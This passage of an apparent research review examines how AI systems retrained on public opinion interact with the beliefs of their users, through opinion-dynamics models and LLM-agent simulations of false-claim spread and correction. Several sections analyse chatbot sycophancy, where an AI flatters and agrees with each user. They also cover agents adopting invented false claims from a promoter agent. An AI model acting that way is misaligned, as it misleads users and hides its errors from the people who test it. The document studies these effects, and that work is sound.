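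With ordinary training, eight repeats moved a model's log-odds by about 1.0 on average, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 73% without any new evidence. After the special training, they moved it by about 0.1, or from 50% to 52%. The models' responses to new evidence also became more accurate, so the training had not simply made them less responsive to everything. The improvement held up in a simulated loop in which a more confident model led people to repeat its claims more often.

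The method needs a label on every report showing its origin, but real conversations rarely include one. A user who writes that the wells are unsafe may not remember whether the idea came from a test, a neighbour or last month's chat.

For the same reason, companies can't break the loop just by removing AI-written text from their training data. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that this does not restore the independence of the people who write the rest. A comment someone wrote without help can still express a belief that came from a chatbot.

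The usual checks might also miss the problem. In the mathematical model of *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), heavy reliance on AI brings the AI's output closer to what people say while both move away from the facts. A company that tested its AI by comparing its answers with public opinion would wrongly conclude that the AI was improving.

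## Models that add social ties to an AI retrained on public opinion

Users in the lock-in model learn from the AI but never talk to each other. Two economic models from 2026 include both social ties between people and an AI that learns from the public. In one, people average their beliefs, so the AI can only change whose opinion counts. In the other, errors can grow without limit, but only if people exaggerate what they hear from each other.

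### An AI inside DeGroot averaging

Acemoglu and colleagues start with people who each have one piece of private information, such as the result of a single well test, and never receive any more. They then add an AI, which they call an aggregator, to DeGroot averaging. The AI and the people update as follows:

*a*(*t*+1) = *ρ* *a*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*) Σᵢ *v*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*t*)

*p*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − *β*ᵢ) Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t*) + *β*ᵢ *a*(*t*)

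In each round, the AI keeps a share *ρ* of its old output *a* and takes the rest from people's current beliefs, so a low *ρ* means fast retraining. The training weights *v*ᵢ sum to one and set how much each person's views count in the training data. The weight is large for someone who posts constantly and zero for someone who never writes online. Each person gives the AI a weight of *β*ᵢ and divides the remaining weight between themselves and the people they listen to. In the first round, people hear only each other, and the AI forms its first output from their starting beliefs.

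Suppose two friends have equally good information and start with estimates of 90 and 30, so the best combined estimate is 60. Each gives the other's view as much weight as their own. The AI learns only from the first friend and keeps half of its old output each round. Both friends give the AI a weight of 0.2.

| Round | AI | Each friend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 |
| 2 | 75 | 66 |
| 3 | 70.5 | 67.8 |
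| 4 | 69.2 | 68.3 |
| Long run | 68.6 | 68.6 |

Without the AI, the friends would have agreed on 60 after one round and stayed there, but with it they end up 8.6 points too high.

The result follows from the influence weights. If *w* is the AI's influence weight, the friends have 1 − *w* between them. The AI keeps half of its own output and the friends each give it a weight of 0.2, so *w* = 0.5*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 2/7. The AI's output in round 1 counts for 2/7 of the final belief, and the view the friends share in that round counts for 5/7. The first friend supplied all of the AI's output and half of the shared view, so that friend's starting view counts for 2/7 + 5/14, or about 64%, of the final belief, and the second friend's counts for about 36%.

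For any network, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the final belief is

*p*\*\* = (*v* + *zT*) *p*(0) / (1 + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ), where *z* = (1 − *ρ*) *v* [*I* − (*I* − *B*)*T*]⁻¹

*B* is a table with the reliance weights *β*ᵢ on its diagonal, and *z*ᵢ is person *i*'s influence divided by the AI's. For the two friends, *z* is 1.5 and 1.

The final belief is still a weighted average of the starting ones, so the worst that can happen is that everyone adopts one person's starting view. Acemoglu and colleagues compare their results to model collapse, in which AI systems get worse as they train on AI output, but beliefs in their model can't keep getting worse indefinitely.

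### A majority and a minority

Most of the paper's results concern a population divided into two groups, with ties more likely within a group than between groups. For example, a town's majority might be twice as large as its minority, and two people might be five times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. Majority members then have an average of 11 contacts for every 7 that a minority member has, because more people belong to their group. A person's influence in this network is proportional to their number of contacts, so the majority has 76% of the influence but only 67% of the information. If the majority's well tests average 100 and the minority's average 0, the town settles at 75.9 instead of 66.7, a learning gap of 9.2 points.

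The table shows what happens if everyone gives a weight of 0.2 to an AI that keeps half of its old output each round.

| Share of training data from the majority | Final belief | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75.9 | 9.2 |
| 90% | 82.4 | 15.7 |
| 67%, its share of the population | 71.6 | 4.9 |
| 56% | 66.7 | 0 |
| 30% | 54.6 | 12.1 |

The AI helps if the majority supplies between 36% and 76% of its data. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a range exists for any combination of network and AI use. They also prove that when both groups rely on the AI equally, an AI whose data lean heavily towards the majority (more than 80% in this town) always widens the gap, and the gap grows as the groups become more separate.

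A company might try to correct for the majority's influence by giving the minority extra weight in the training data. How well this works depends on how separate the groups are. In the next table, the majority supplies 40% of the data and everyone gives the AI a weight of 0.05.

| How many times likelier ties are within a group | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully mixed) | 0 | 2.4 |
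| 5 | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 13.1 | 14.6 |

In a fully mixed town, there is nothing to correct, so the extra weight only causes an error. When the groups hardly speak to each other, the AI becomes the main link between them, and its training weights largely determine what the town believes. Even slight reliance on the AI then leads to overcorrection.

### Why fast retraining makes the AI's help unreliable

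A company cannot know exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on its AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any training weights would reduce the learning gap across a whole range of networks, however much each group relies on the AI. Their main result is that a range of weights does so when *ρ*, which measures how much of its old output the AI keeps, is above a threshold, while practically no weights do below it.

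Their proof shows that the threshold is at least one half, but it can be much higher. If one group is twice the size of the other and ties are between 5 and 41 times more likely within a group than between groups, solving their equations gives a threshold of about 0.98. To reach that threshold, the AI would have to change so slowly that half of its original output remained after 34 rounds.

This test is very demanding because it includes cases in which one group relies on the AI almost completely and the other almost ignores it. The results are much more optimistic if both groups rely on it equally. The final belief then lies between the one people would have reached without AI and the average of their starting beliefs, weighted as in the AI's training. An AI whose data match the population therefore always reduces the gap, however fast it retrains.

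Unequal use of the AI can change this. Suppose that in the town with a gap of 9.2 points, the training data match the population but only the minority uses the AI, giving it a weight of 0.2. The gap rises to 10.9 points because minority members now listen less to each other and more to an AI that gets two thirds of its data from the majority. If only the majority uses the AI, the gap falls to 3.0 points. A company could guard against much of this problem by finding out who uses its AI, which is easier than mapping who talks to whom.

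The benefit of slow retraining also depends heavily on the model's starting conditions. As *ρ* approaches one, the final belief approaches the AI's first output, which the AI forms from everyone's private information before anyone has spoken. A slowly retrained AI therefore preserves independent evidence. Real training data come from people who have been talking to each other for years, so slow retraining would also preserve any distortions their conversations had already produced. If everyone had agreed on 75.9 before the AI was first trained, the AI would keep producing 75.9 no matter how slowly it was retrained.

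Slow retraining is also harmful if the first data set was one-sided. In the two-friend example, the first friend's share of the final belief is 59% if the AI keeps a tenth of its old output each round, 64% if it keeps half, and 83% if it keeps nine tenths.

It is hard to say which side of the threshold today's chatbots are on. A round in the model is one exchange of opinions, so a chatbot that relies on year-old training data changes very slowly compared with the rounds, but one that searches the web before answering can reflect a new opinion within hours.

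### Local and global aggregators

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single AI with several specialised ones. This version of the model has two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one of them. The majority might know about the town's factories and the minority about its farms. Each topic has a local aggregator, which could be a newspaper, a professional body or an AI trained for one field. The aggregator learns only from the informed group, and that group relies on it more than the other group does.

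People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of 0, and their neighbours average in that 0 as if it were evidence. If the best estimate on both topics is 100, the same town settles on the following values.

| | Topic the majority knows | Topic the minority knows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76 | 24 |
| One AI, data in proportion to population | 72 | 28 |
| Local aggregators | 86 | 51 |

In this example, the single AI has a weight of 0.2 with everyone. Each local aggregator has a weight of 0.2 with the informed group and 0.1 with the other. All of them keep half of their old output each round.

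Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators always improve on having none, for both topics, and that replacing them with a single AI makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic. This is because a single AI uses the same training weights for both topics, so if the majority's starting beliefs get 72% of the influence on one topic, they get 72% on the other. The two final values must therefore add up to 100, and raising one lowers the other. With local aggregators, the values always add up to more than 100 (137 in the table).

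This is a weaker argument against large general-purpose chatbots than it may seem, because "global" here means using one set of training weights for every topic. A company could train a single model to rely on farmers about crops and on engineers about machines, and that model would count as local. The theorem also gives local aggregators an advantage by assuming that somebody already knows which group is informed. People often disagree about exactly that, as with vaccines.

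### A model in which errors can grow

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, follow the size of people's errors instead of the beliefs themselves. If *e*ᵢ is person *i*'s error, *ē* the average error and *q* the AI's error, then

*e*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − *δ*) [ *α*(1 − *μ*) Σⱼ *S*ᵢⱼ *e*ⱼ(*t*) + *μ*(1 − *κ*) *q*(*t*) ]

*q*(*t*+1) = *γ* *q*(*t*) + (1 − *γ*) *ē*(*t*)

People get a share *μ* of their information from the AI and the rest from each other. *S* contains the weights people give to one another's information, which sum to one for each listener. *α* measures whether errors grow or shrink as people pass them on, for example through repetition, resharing and the ranking of posts on social media. Checking and forgetting remove a share *δ* of all errors each round. A regulator or company can also use upstream filtering, which removes a share *κ* of the AI's error before people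 see it. When the AI retrains, it keeps a share *γ* of its old error and takes the rest from the public.

Conversation evens out differences between people, so in the long run only the average error and the AI's error matter. They follow an update matrix with the rows (*m*, *b*) and (1 − *γ*, *γ*), where *m* = (1 − *δ*)*α*(1 − *μ*) and *b* = (1 − *δ*)*μ*(1 − *κ*). The rows add up to *m* + *b* and to 1. The amplification factor of such a matrix always lies between its row sums, so it is below 1 exactly when *m* + *b* is below 1. Errors therefore die out if

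(1 − *δ*) [ *α*(1 − *μ*) + *μ*(1 − *κ*) ] < 1

Suppose people catch 10% of errors, get 30% of their information from AI and exaggerate errors by 20% when passing them on (*δ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.3, *α* = 1.2). Without filtering, the left side is 0.9 × (0.84 + 0.3) = 1.026, so errors grow. To stop the growth, 0.3(1 − *κ*) must be at most 1/0.9 − 0.84, or about 0.271, which requires filtering out about 10% of the AI's error.

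### What the condition implies

The expression in square brackets, *α*(1 − *μ*) + *μ*(1 − *κ*), is a weighted average of *α* and 1 − *κ*. Since 1 − *κ* is never more than 1, errors can grow only if *α*(1 − *δ*) is above 1, which means they would have grown even without any AI. So with a fixed rate of checking, the AI in this model can never destabilise a population that was stable on its own.

Relying more on AI can stabilise an unstable population, because it replaces conversations that exaggerate errors with an AI that returns them at the same size or smaller. Throughout the table, *δ* is 0.1 and *α* is 1.2.

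| Share of information from AI | Filtering needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | Even perfect filtering is not enough |
| 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 40% | 2% |
| 50% | None |

Bos and Bosi conclude the opposite, that greater use of AI requires stronger filtering. They derive this for the case in which *α*(1 − *δ*) is below 1. In that case, the required filtering given by their formula does rise with AI use, but it is always negative, so no filtering is needed. For example, with *α* = 1.05 and *δ* = 0.1, it rises from −25% at an AI share of 30% to −15% at 60%. When the required filtering is positive, it falls as AI use rises.

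The speed of retraining does not appear in the condition either and affects only how fast errors grow or fade. In the example without filtering, errors double about every 35 rounds if the AI replaces 90% of its old error each time, and about every 94 rounds if it replaces 10%. When the population is stable, faster retraining removes the AI's old errors sooner. In the averaging model, by contrast, the speed of retraining affects where beliefs end up.

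An AI that never retrained would stabilise the population more effectively, because its error would not grow along with everyone else's. With the same numbers and a fixed AI error, people's average error would settle at about 1.1 times the AI's. An AI retrained on public opinion is still better for the population than no AI, since without one errors would grow by 8% per round.

### Whether people amplify errors

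The danger in this model depends on *α*, which Bos and Bosi do not estimate from data. They derive their equation from a rule in which people average their beliefs with weights that sum to one. That rule corresponds to an *α* of 1, and they add the amplification only at the end. Averaging can even reduce errors. If Tom's estimate is 10 points too high and Olga's is 10 points too low, their average is right. But the model includes only the size of each error, not its direction, so the two errors don't cancel and an AI that learns from both people ends up with the full error.

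*α* could still be above 1, because a rumour may become more dramatic with each retelling and social media may show the most misleading version to the most people. The choice of *α* also determined whether Tom and Olga's shared error grew in the earlier example. Even if *α* is above 1, errors can't grow forever. Bos and Bosi's equation is an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, so it can show that small errors start to grow but not how large they become.

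### People who stop checking

AI could still destabilise a stable population if it led people to check less. Bos and Bosi add a model of this in which each person decides how much effort to put into checking. The benefits depend on the value of accuracy (*θ*) and on how much other people's checking makes one's own more worthwhile (*φ*). The costs depend on the effort itself (*c*) and on how much harder a distorted AI makes checking (*λ*). In this network, everyone chooses the same effort:

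effort = (*θ* − *λμq*) / (*c* − *φα*)

More AI use or a larger AI error reduces checking. If people catch 20% of errors without AI and *α* is 1.2, the amplification factor is 0.96 and errors fade. If they then get 30% of their information from AI and catch only 10% of errors, the left side of the stability condition rises to 1.026 and errors grow.

However, AI use affects effort only through the product *μq*, which is close to zero when the AI is nearly accurate. If checking responded to the AI's error as that error changed, small errors would still fade, but a large one could reduce checking enough to persist. A serious failure by a widely used AI would then be more dangerous than a steady series of minor mistakes. The model also assumes that a less reliable AI discourages checking, but people might instead check more once they notice mistakes.

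### Filtering the AI before people see it

Upstream filtering could include accuracy tests, fact-checking layers and audits of training data. Bos and Bosi argue that only such measures can restore stability, and that fact-checking by users is not enough once errors have entered the retraining loop. Their own condition doesn't support this, because checking reduces errors from people as well as those from the AI. In the main example, three changes would each bring the population to the threshold:

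- filtering out 10% of the AI's error
- raising the share of errors that people catch from 10% to 12.3%
- reducing *α* from 1.2 to 1.16, for example by showing people fewer reshared posts

Which of the three measures is best depends on how hard each is to carry out, which the condition leaves out. Filtering may be easier to organise because a few companies run the most popular chatbots, while better checking would require millions of people to change their habits. But when people get little of their information from AI, even a perfect filter cannot stop them from amplifying each other's errors, a limit the other two measures do not share.

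Filtering can also target particular people or platforms. In an extension of the model, its effect depends on the average amount of filtering, weighted by influence. If 2% of accounts have 20% of the influence, filtering out all of the AI's error before it reaches those accounts has the same effect as filtering out 20% of it for everyone, which is twice the amount needed in the example. This assumes that the AI also learns from people in proportion to their influence.

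Segregation does not change the threshold, but it makes errors within one community fade more slowly. Bos and Bosi conclude that divided societies need stricter filtering to keep errors below a given level over a limited period. Their proof only compares upper limits on the errors, so it does not establish that a divided society would actually have larger errors.

### What agreement with each user would change

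In both models, the AI gives everyone the same answer, so neither includes sycophancy or can show what happens when an AI both learns from the public and agrees with each user. Real chatbots adapt to the person they are talking to. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared generic replies with replies from chatbot models that had personal information about the user. In debates, the personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion than the generic one 70.4% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no difference. Giving one of the chatbot models tested neutral text instead of personal information had no significant effect.

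The averaging model can include agreement by having the AI move its answer halfway from its common view to the user's own. This weakens the AI's influence on the group, which can help or hurt. For the two friends, whose AI learned from one-sided data, the first friend's share of the final belief falls from 64% to 58%, closer to the fair 50%. In the town with proportional training data, the learning gap rises from 4.9 points to 6.5, because the AI does less to correct the majority's excess influence. An AI that agreed completely would be the mirror described earlier, which has no effect on the final belief when everyone relies on it equally. Similarly, in the model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), once an AI has fully adapted to its user, its effect drops out of the equation for where the population settles.

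Another kind of agreement is more worrying because it can keep friends' views apart permanently. Suppose the two friends support opposing parties, and the AI shifts its answers to each friend by a fixed 10 points towards that friend's side, as in the model Conlon and Schwardmann use. If both friends take the answers at face value, their views stay 4 points apart. Their average view doesn't change as long as the AI learns equally from both, because the shifts cancel out.

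But if the AI learns only from the first friend, their average view drifts about 0.3 points per round towards the first friend's party and does not settle. The AI flatters the first friend, learns from the flattered opinion, and passes it on to both of them. Neither the flattery nor the one-sided data would cause this drift alone. If the first friend supplied two thirds of the data, the drift would be about 0.1 points per round. The drift would stop if both friends corrected for the flattery. This is only an illustration, but it shows how an AI that agrees with both sides could move a whole population towards the side that writes more of its training data.

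In Bos and Bosi's model, suppose that a share *s* of the AI's error copies the user's own error and the rest is the same for everyone. If the AI repeats the user's error at its original size, the threshold without filtering doesn't change. If it multiplies the user's error by *g*, the condition without filtering becomes

(1 − *δ*) [ *α*(1 − *μ*) + *μ*(1 − *s* + *sg*) ] < 1

An AI that exaggerates can therefore destabilise a population whose members don't amplify each other's errors. With *α* at 1, *δ* at 0.1, *μ* at 0.3 and *s* at one half, *g* would have to be above 1.74 for this to happen. That is a lot of exaggeration, and Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot moved people towards the middle instead. Because the model follows only the size of errors, it doesn't show whether such a population would become polarized or reach a false consensus.

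When an AI agrees with its users, upstream filtering becomes harder, even if the AI doesn't exaggerate. A company that tests its AI with neutral questions will find the errors the AI makes with everyone but miss those it makes only with users who already believe them. If half of the AI's error copies the user's and the filter misses that half, the filtering needed in the main example rises from 10% of the common error to 19%. If more than about 90% of the error copies the user's, removing all of the common error is not enough. To find the copied errors, a company would have to test its AI with users who state false beliefs and check whether its answers change.

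## Simulations that use language models in place of people

The models described so far assume a rule for how people respond to one another, such as averaging their beliefs or adding up endorsements. Some researchers replace this rule with a language model. They link agents in a network and use a language model to run each one, giving it a short description of who the agent is and what it currently thinks. In each round, the agents read their neighbours' messages or a summary of their neighbours' views, then state their own opinion again. An agent's "belief" here is the answer it gives when asked.

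The 100-agent lock-in simulation worked roughly this way, and its instructions probably explain much of its result. The same concern applies to the newer studies.

### How many endorsements an agent needs

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured the rule before putting any agents in a network. They showed a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. The prompt stated how many of the agent's ten peers had accepted the claim and added that the others had not weighed in. The agent had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the researchers converted the scores for the two answers, *s*(adopt) and *s*(decline), into a probability:

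*p*(adopt) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*(adopt) − *s*(decline))))

The difference between the scores is therefore the log-odds that the agent adopts the claim.

As the number of endorsing peers rose from zero to ten, the probability that the agent adopted the claim followed an S-shaped curve like the one for complex contagion. The threshold, the number of peers at which this probability passed 50%, depended on how plausible the claim was. In a repeat with another model, Mistral-7B, it was 2.1 peers for a plausible temperature, 5.2 for a borderline one and 9.9 for an implausible one. For a plausible claim, the Qwen agent's threshold was three peers when they were described as experts and 9.4 when they were described as unreliable. Agents that were themselves described as credulous adopted claims after a single endorsement, while those described as hardened sceptics never adopted them.

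The shape of the curve is less informative than it looks, because the agent's standard description included the instruction "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", which almost defines a threshold. But the instruction doesn't specify how many peers are enough, so the differences between plausible and implausible claims are still evidence about the model.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found a similar curve without describing the agent's character, though their prompt asked the agent to consider its peers' responses. They told a model that it had answered yes or no to a question and what percentage of its ten peers had given the opposite answer, then asked for its final answer. On questions about green energy, Gemini 1.5 Flash typically switched when about 74% of its peers disagreed. GPT-4o-mini switched at only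 40% to 50%, so it sometimes changed its answer even when most of its peers agreed with it.

The threshold also depended on the direction of the change. When the question was whether the agent felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits, Gemini switched from yes to no at 55% disagreement, but from no to yes only at 95%. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then used this question in networks of 100 agents, split 20 to 80 at the start. Every network quickly reached consensus when the minority started with yes, but a fully connected network never did when the minority started with no.

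The two thresholds explain this difference. In a fully connected network, a member of the minority sees that about 80% of the others disagree, which is enough to switch its answer from yes to no but not from no to yes. A small asymmetry in how a model answers a question can therefore determine which minority opinion survives.

### A consensus that outlasts the pressure behind it

Banerjee and Moghaddas next linked 30 agents and made a few of them believers. At each step, the model calculated every undecided agent's chance of adopting the claim from the share of its neighbours who believed it. Moderately plausible claims spread to 67% of agents in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to know each other, compared with 43% in random networks. This is typical of complex contagion, because believers in a cluster often share neighbours, who can then receive several endorsements.

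To test whether a consensus would last, the researchers added permanent believers, gradually raised their share of the population, and then lowered it again. It took considerable pressure from these believers to get a claim accepted, but once everyone had accepted it, no one stopped believing it after the pressure was gone. The difference between the rising and falling phases was largest for the least plausible claims.

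For example, suppose agents adopt a claim when seven of their ten peers accept it, but give it up only when fewer than two do. A campaign would have to get about 70% of the population to accept the claim before the rest adopted it. Once everyone believed it, more than 80% would have to give it up before the others followed.

Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that a consensus is far harder to remove than to establish, but they tested only what happens when support is withdrawn. No agent argued against the claim, and the agents never learned the next day's actual temperature. Under those conditions, an agent whose peers all accept the claim has little reason to drop it, so the experiment doesn't show how well a consensus would survive a correction.

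### False claims, their sources and corrections

A larger study, *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), did test corrections. It used 540 invented false claims that some nonexistent thing belonged to a category. In the main experiments, one agent in a group of six promoted the claim, and the other five had no instructions to favour it. The agents exchanged messages for ten rounds, kept private memories and searched a small simulated web. Every round, the promoter and any other agent that accepted the claim published a supporting article.

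When Yu and colleagues asked ten models about the claims directly, the models accepted at most 9% of them. After ten rounds of interaction, average acceptance ranged from 35% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. Larger models did not reliably accept fewer claims. Acceptance rose with size across three Qwen models, from 85% to 90% to 94.5%. The three most recent models tested, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, accepted the fewest claims, though GPT-5.5 accepted half.

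Plausible claims spread more widely, but even impossible ones were usually accepted. Across four Qwen models, acceptance was 98% for highly plausible claims and 82% for impossible ones. Acceptance was also higher for claims about commerce (98%) than for claims about mathematics (72%). Adding promoters made only a modest difference, because one was already enough to convince most of the group. In groups of ten, raising the number of promoters from one to five increased acceptance among the rest from 83% to 89%.

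It is unclear how much of this acceptance spread from agent to agent. Each search returned three pages, and none of the original background pages mentioned the invented thing. By the third round, the promoter had published enough articles to fill all three results by itself. Acceptance also stayed high when the other agents published nothing, and for most models it hardly depended on who could message whom. The agents may largely have been reading the same misleading source. Believing the more plausible claims was not unreasonable, since several articles supported each claim and nothing contradicted it.

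That also helps explain why the beliefs lasted. Yu and colleagues removed the promoter halfway through but left its articles online and the other agents' memories intact. Over the next five rounds, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. The researchers then compared several ways to reduce acceptance.

| Measure | Agents accepting the claim at the end |
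|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Original web pages labelled as official | 83.4% |
| Agents reminded to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Articles refuting the claim added to the web | 57.1% |
| Correction sent directly to every agent | 27.8% |

The first two measures were in place from the start, and the corrections began after the promoter had left. A general warning had little effect, like the sycophancy labels tested on people, while a specific correction worked much better. Direct messages probably worked better than articles because an article has to compete with the false ones for a place in the search results. The 27.8% figure also suggests that the lock-in that Banerjee and Moghaddas saw depends partly on nobody contradicting the consensus.

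### Whether agents yield to any peer

If agents gave way to whoever spoke to them, a network would mostly spread views that were already common, but a small minority could win if agents favoured its view. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents discuss the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship once every part has been replaced. In each exchange, one agent argued for its view, and the other accepted, rejected or ignored it.

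Some populations discussed the statement that the ship was the same, and others discussed the statement that it was different. Both came to agree with the statement they were given, so its wording determined what they concluded about the ship.

The researchers first described this as sycophancy. The journal version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), argues instead that agents adopt a peer's view more readily the more it favours the statement under discussion. The acceptance rates in the earlier version fit this description better for Mistral agents, which seldom accepted a view that disagreed with the statement, than for Llama agents, which accepted almost any view, including strong disagreement.

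In a follow-up, *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) tested the favoured view as a minority position. They started some populations with 10 agents who strongly agreed that the ship was the same and 90 who strongly disagreed. They also varied homophily, the tendency of agents to be linked to others who share their view.

With Llama 3.2, the minority's side won when all links ran between the two camps, but the population mostly stayed divided when the camps were more separate. With Gemma 3, almost nobody changed their mind in any network. The researchers then told agents how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. Llama populations moved towards the minority's side at every level of homophily except complete separation, while Gemma populations did so only when all links ran between the camps. The Llama result is hard to explain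 as conformity, because in the more separated networks most of an agent's neighbours disagreed with the minority.

These results come from one philosophical puzzle, two small models and a single network for each level of homophily. Whenever an agent rejected a peer's view, the simulation also moved the agent's view further from the peer's, a rule that people may not follow.

An agent can also drift towards its model's default view. Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026), in *To Manipulate or Not*, ran 480 debates about whether human activity or natural processes are the main cause of climate change. One agent in each pair had instructions to argue a position or stay neutral, and the other had no assigned view. The gap between the agents' views shrank by 1.26 points on a seven-point scale when both used GPT-6 Luna, but grew by 0.7 to 0.8 points when Luna debated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

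When Luna was not assigned a view, it strongly favoured human causes from the start and hardly changed its position. When it was assigned one, it drifted towards human causes whichever model it debated. Two copies of the same model can therefore converge because they share a default view, even if neither persuades the other.

Language models sometimes change their answers even without seeing a peer's. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o answered difficult multiple-choice questions and then saw other agents' answers. Of the answers that changed, 55% also changed when the model reconsidered the question alone. Only about 29% of all cases passed a strict test for conformity, in which the model kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it.

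### Whether a simulated cascade says anything about the public

The most serious objection to using these simulations as evidence about people is that the agents may share the agreeableness under study. Companies train language models to be helpful and pleasant, and that training also affects the models that simulate members of the public. A false belief may therefore spread through a simulated town because the agents agree more readily than people would. This problem especially affects simulations in which models play both the chatbot and its users, such as Grisold and Schneider's.

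Direct evidence shows that a model's own leanings shape the outcome. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, describes a study of simulated partisan debates. Agents converged towards the model's bias even when playing opposing sides, and their behaviour changed when the researchers altered that bias through further training.

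The choice of model can determine whether a population reaches consensus. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. They also ran groups that answered the same survey repeatedly without discussion. Opinions were scored from −1 to 1, and the table shows their standard deviation, which started at 0.47.

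| Model playing every agent | Final spread with discussion | Final spread without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much without discussion as with it, so their agreement after discussion doesn't show that they persuaded each other. Discussion did matter when the agents had firmer starting positions. No agent left its assigned side without discussion, but 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents ended up on the other side when they discussed the issue. Adding a group without discussion is an easy way to separate the effect of discussion from convergence that would happen anyway, and the 100-agent lock-in simulation would have been more convincing with one.

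The bias could also make a simulation understate, rather than exaggerate, how far a false belief would spread. On a question like climate change, where a model already gives the accepted answer consistently, agents may return to that answer more reliably than the public would.

### The defence, and a test against real discussions

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend using language models to simulate people. They list sycophancy among five problems they think researchers can solve, but concede that it may be harder to remove than some of the others because it comes directly from training models to follow instructions. They suggest reducing the influence of that training, or asking a model to act as an expert predicting what a person would do rather than to play that person.

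Anthis and colleagues also point to some close matches with human data. Across 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. Agents based on long interviews with 1,052 people predicted those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than a false alarm.

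These successes involve individuals answering questions, but small errors can accumulate once agents respond to each other. Suppose each round of discussion removes 5% of the disagreement between real people but 20% of the disagreement between agents. After one round, the two groups look similar. After ten, 60% of the original disagreement remains among the people and 11% among the agents.

*DEBATE*, by Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), is the closest test of group behaviour, comparing simulated discussions with real ones. The researchers recorded 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four, discussing topics such as euthanasia and astrology. Participants exchanged posts and chat messages with each of the other three, and gave their opinions privately before and after. The researchers then built an agent for each participant from that person's background, opening opinion and first post, and had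 the agents discuss the topics with one another.

Real discussions reduced the spread of people's private opinions within each group by only 0.10 points on a six-point scale. In discussions between agents run by Llama-3.1-8B, the spread fell by 0.34 points. The agents moved towards their partners' views, as people did, but too strongly. In one case, a participant who thought the mainstream news was biased still thought so at the end, while the corresponding agent said it had changed its mind and moved to the opposite end of the scale.

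Training the model on other groups' discussions reduced the fall in spread to 0.06, much closer to the human figure. It also helped on topics the model had not seen in training and with two other models. This is good evidence for Anthis and colleagues' argument that excessive agreement is at least partly correctable. But the trained agents still made errors about how individuals' opinions changed, and the discussions lasted less than half an hour. None of the participants consulted a chatbot, so the test can't show whether agents respond to an agreeable adviser as people do.

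Answering the objection would require human data. Researchers could show people the same claims and numbers of endorsing peers that Banerjee and Moghaddas gave their agents, then compare the people's response curve with the agents'. A second experiment could establish a belief in a group of people, remove its source and see who still holds it a week later. Until such data exist, the simulated cascades are better suited to suggesting hypotheses than to estimating how far a belief would spread among the public.

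### When the agents are the population of interest

The objection that simulations can get people wrong matters much less when the question is how AI agents influence each other, which is no longer hypothetical. Yu and colleagues point to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and to a 2026 investigation which found that paid services had posted many articles online about a smart wristband that did not exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. Anyone who acted on that advice would have been misled by a false claim that spread through AI systems.

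These experiments may not resemble the systems companies deploy. Many used small models and gave every agent the same one, whereas agents on an open network may run on many different models. The debates between Luna and Gemini suggest that mixing models can prevent convergence. In a separate test by Yu and colleagues, however, a promoter running on a small Qwen model also influenced agents running on other models.

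Tests on a single agent may miss the problem. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that the outcome changes nonlinearly with the number of interacting agents, so a group of 50 may not behave like a larger version of a group of five. The models that Yu and colleagues tested would have looked safe if asked about each claim once, since they rejected or doubted more than 90% of the claims. The correction that worked best relied on an operator who could reach every agent and already knew that the claim was false.
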